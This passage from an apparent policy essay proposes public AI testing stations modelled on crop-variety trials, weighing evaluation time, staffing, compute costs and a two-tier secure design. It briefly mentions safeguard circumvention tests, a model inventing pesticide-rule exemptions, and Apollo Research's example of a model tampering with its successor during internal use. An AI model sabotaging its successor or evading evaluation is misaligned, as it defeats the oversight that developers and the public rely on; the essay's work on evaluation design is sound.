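Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. These evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try simple ways around the safeguards, but they rarely have time to design a new test or repeat one that failed. Stations could do some of this work before they get the model by preparing their questions and software, but they could not prepare for unexpected behaviour.

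The developer may keep changing the model during a longer test, so after 20 business days the evaluators may have tested a version noticeably different from the one customers get.

Some evaluators now have more time. At OpenAI, for example, Transluce has six weeks and Apollo Research has four months. But Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) points out that such assessments may still achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if developers give their findings little weight.

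### What one season can tell a buyer

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 about four months apart. Varieties in Ohio's corn and soybean trials turn over at a similar pace, and many get only one season of testing. Laura Lindsey told Ehmke that wheat varieties change more slowly.

A second season is valuable because one summer's weather can affect every site in the state. If a wet year favours a particular hybrid, adding more sites in the same year will not remove all of its luck. A buyer should therefore expect only part of its lead to continue:

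expected true lead = observed lead × T / (T + E)

Here T is the variance of the hybrids' true yields, and E is the variance of the errors in a one-season result, including chance effects of the weather. Suppose true yields typically differ from the average by 10 bushels an acre, and the errors are also typically 10 bushels, so T and E are both 100. If a hybrid finishes 20 bushels above average, its true yield is probably about 10 bushels above average.

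If both follow a bell curve, there is still about a 92% chance that the hybrid really is better than average. A second season would halve E, and the same 20-bushel lead would then suggest a true lead of about 13. One season is therefore enough to avoid the worst hybrids and pick from a good group, but it can't reliably identify the best one.

Lindsey advises farmers to combine Ohio's results with seed companies' data and information about pest resistance. She also warns that an older variety bought to save money may perform worse than a newer one. An old hybrid with three seasons of mediocre results is safer than an untested one only in that the farmer knows how it performs.

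Weather doesn't affect AI models, so a station doesn't need to wait a year to test the same version again. However, Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions change.

If a developer replaces a model after 13 weeks, buyers have nine weeks to use a station's results if it publishes them after four weeks, but only three if it takes ten. Old results can still make the next test faster. A station that found a model inventing exemptions to pesticide rules could ask the new model the same questions on the day of its release.

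### Finding the staff

The smaller version of the five-station American network would have to hire 45 technical staff and the larger one 90, compared with over 100 already at Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain will be competing for the same people. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute another £120 million.

The British government pays far more than its normal salaries to attract these people. The institute's advertisement for a *Cyber Security researcher* offers a total of £145,000 at the highest level (a £68,770 base salary plus a £76,230 technical allowance) and £65,000 to £75,000 at the lowest. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute in London, was advertising an AI security post at £45,505 to £51,465, so even the government's lowest offer was at least a quarter higher. The jobs may not be equivalent,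 but a university station that offered ordinary research salaries would probably struggle to recruit.

CAISI has struggled to keep even its leaders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. Other staff have also left. The centre, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent leader in November.

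People who can write questions hard enough for the best models are scarce in other professions too. Esposito and Zhang studied the pay of more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals at micro1, a company that places experts in AI training and evaluation work. These experts earned on average 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of the tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. The data come from a single company, but they suggest that a station cannot replace a few excellent question writers with many average ones.

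Private evaluation is also concentrated. METR has a team at Anthropic and is one of the four assessors in OpenAI's pilot. The supply of evaluators is growing, since Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but many of the new ones will need training. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, as well as waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The waiting periods would protect independence but make the shortage worse for a while.

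A small station is vulnerable when people leave. If two of its eight technical staff maintain the test software and each has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, there is a 36% chance of losing at least one of them. A central laboratory with 40 staff could more easily move someone into the job.

Local tests need fewer of these specialists. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people who know the setting where an AI system operates, and sometimes the community it affects. Land-grant universities already employ experts on pesticides and farm finance, who could write questions and judge answers part-time while a few engineers ran the models. The shortage of specialists is therefore a stronger argument against setting up five cyberweapons testing teams than against testing local advice in five places.

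### The cost of long tests

An agent that works for hours may process millions of tokens in one attempt. The joint cybersecurity exercise of July 2025 allowed up to 5 million. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used all 5 million would cost $50, compared with the $4 assumed for the core tests in the earlier example.

At $50 a run, each station's 3,000 runs in that example would cost $150,000 per release. Repeating them for 20 releases a year would cost $3 million, ten times each station's computing budget in the cheaper network. If the stations took turns, each would still need $1.8 million.

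A station could instead choose 30 long tasks and give the new model and the check three attempts at each. This would cost $9,000 per release, or $180,000 a year. But if a model succeeds 60% of the time and half the variation in its results comes from differences in task difficulty, its score would have a standard error of about 7 points. The station could detect a large jump in ability but not reliably rank models of similar ability.

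Developers may offer free computing to help with such bills. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the government's £100 million investment. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the cost of testing. But it shows how easily a public laboratory could come to depend on credits that a developer might not renew after a bad result.

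### Dividing the work by sensitivity

The most promising answer to these problems is a two-tier network. Most stations would test released models and products on subjects that are safe to discuss openly. One or two secure sites would test unreleased models, as well as released ones on hazardous subjects such as biological weapons.

A secure site need not hold a copy of the model. Its staff could work at the developer's offices or through a controlled connection that keeps the weights on the company's computers. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that such a site might have:

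- At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model before release and receive basic information about it. This may be enough for a minor update.
- The middle level also lets them train the model further on their own data and see some of its internal signals. It would suit a release with a significant jump in ability.
- The highest level gives them a full view of the model's internal workings and comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it. They would need this for a dramatic advance, or when the decision to release depends on their results.

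The other stations would not reach even the lowest level, because all three levels involve access before release. They could still answer many of buyers' questions.

| Question | Public stations | Secure sites |
|---|---|---|
| Which product gives better advice on a state's pesticide rules? | Yes, after release | Yes, if a station supplies the questions |
| Has a product become worse since its last test? | Yes, by repeating the test | Only if they keep testing it after release |
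| Can customers get around the safeguards? | Yes, on subjects that are not hazardous | Yes |
| Could the model help to make a weapon if its safeguards failed? | No | Yes, with a helpful-only version |
| Is the model safe enough to release? | No, their evidence comes too late | They can provide evidence before the decision |
| Is the company using its unreleased models safely? | No | Only if they can also examine the company's procedures |

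Public stations would be especially useful for testing AI where people use it. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and that only the first use may need an independent evaluation. A test before release cannot cover every such use, because many of the products do not exist yet.

Testing a product already in use can require records as well as access to the model. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors complete data on time, which hampered their audits. A state that wants its testing station to examine AI in public services should therefore require access to the records in the supplier's contract.

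### What is lost by testing after release

When the public stations find a serious fault, it may already have harmed customers. The AI Security Institute's cybersecurity results show why a few weeks can matter. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

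Suppose a station finds a dangerous hacking skill one month after a closed model's release. If the gap between closed and downloadable models stays the same, defenders have three to six months before people can download a similarly skilled model that no developer can switch off. A secure site that found the skill a month before release would give them five to eight months.

Safeguards can also hide what a released model can do. If a model refuses 500 harmful requests in a row, a public station cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Even if the requests were a fair sample of what criminals would try, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers in a million attempts. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how often customers can use a model may prevent evaluators from asking enough questions for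 a reliable result.

Some dangers arise before any customer sees the model. Apollo Research gives the example of a model that tampers with its successor while the company is still using it internally. Public stations could not observe this directly.

The secure tier would also be less protected against pressure than the wider network. In the earlier example, each station had a 40% chance of giving in to pressure to hide a dangerous fault. If the pressures are unrelated, the chance that two secure sites would both hide it is 16%, compared with 6% for three stations. Two sites inside the same federal department would offer even less protection. One of them should answer to another government or an independent board, if developers agree to give that site access or the law requires them to.

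The public stations could contribute to testing before release by writing questions for the secure sites to run. A station would send its pesticide questions and marking guide in advance, and the secure site would return the scores on the day of release. This would give local experts some influence without giving every station access to the model. But the station could not follow up on a strange answer until the model was released. Stations could reduce this problem by sending staff to work at a secure site for a few months at a time. The staff would also bring new skills back to their stations.

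Public stations will sometimes find hazardous material by accident. A station testing pesticide advice might find that a model explains how to make a related chemical weapon. The station should stop the test, pass the records to a secure site and tell the developer. It could then disclose the fault publicly without explaining how to reproduce it.

Officials or developers might misuse this procedure by calling an embarrassing result hazardous. Kalkar and colleagues say security rules should not let a company suppress an important finding, and the same should apply to a government. Each station should publish how many results it has sent to a secure site. The secure site should have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to publish a summary or explain why it still can't.
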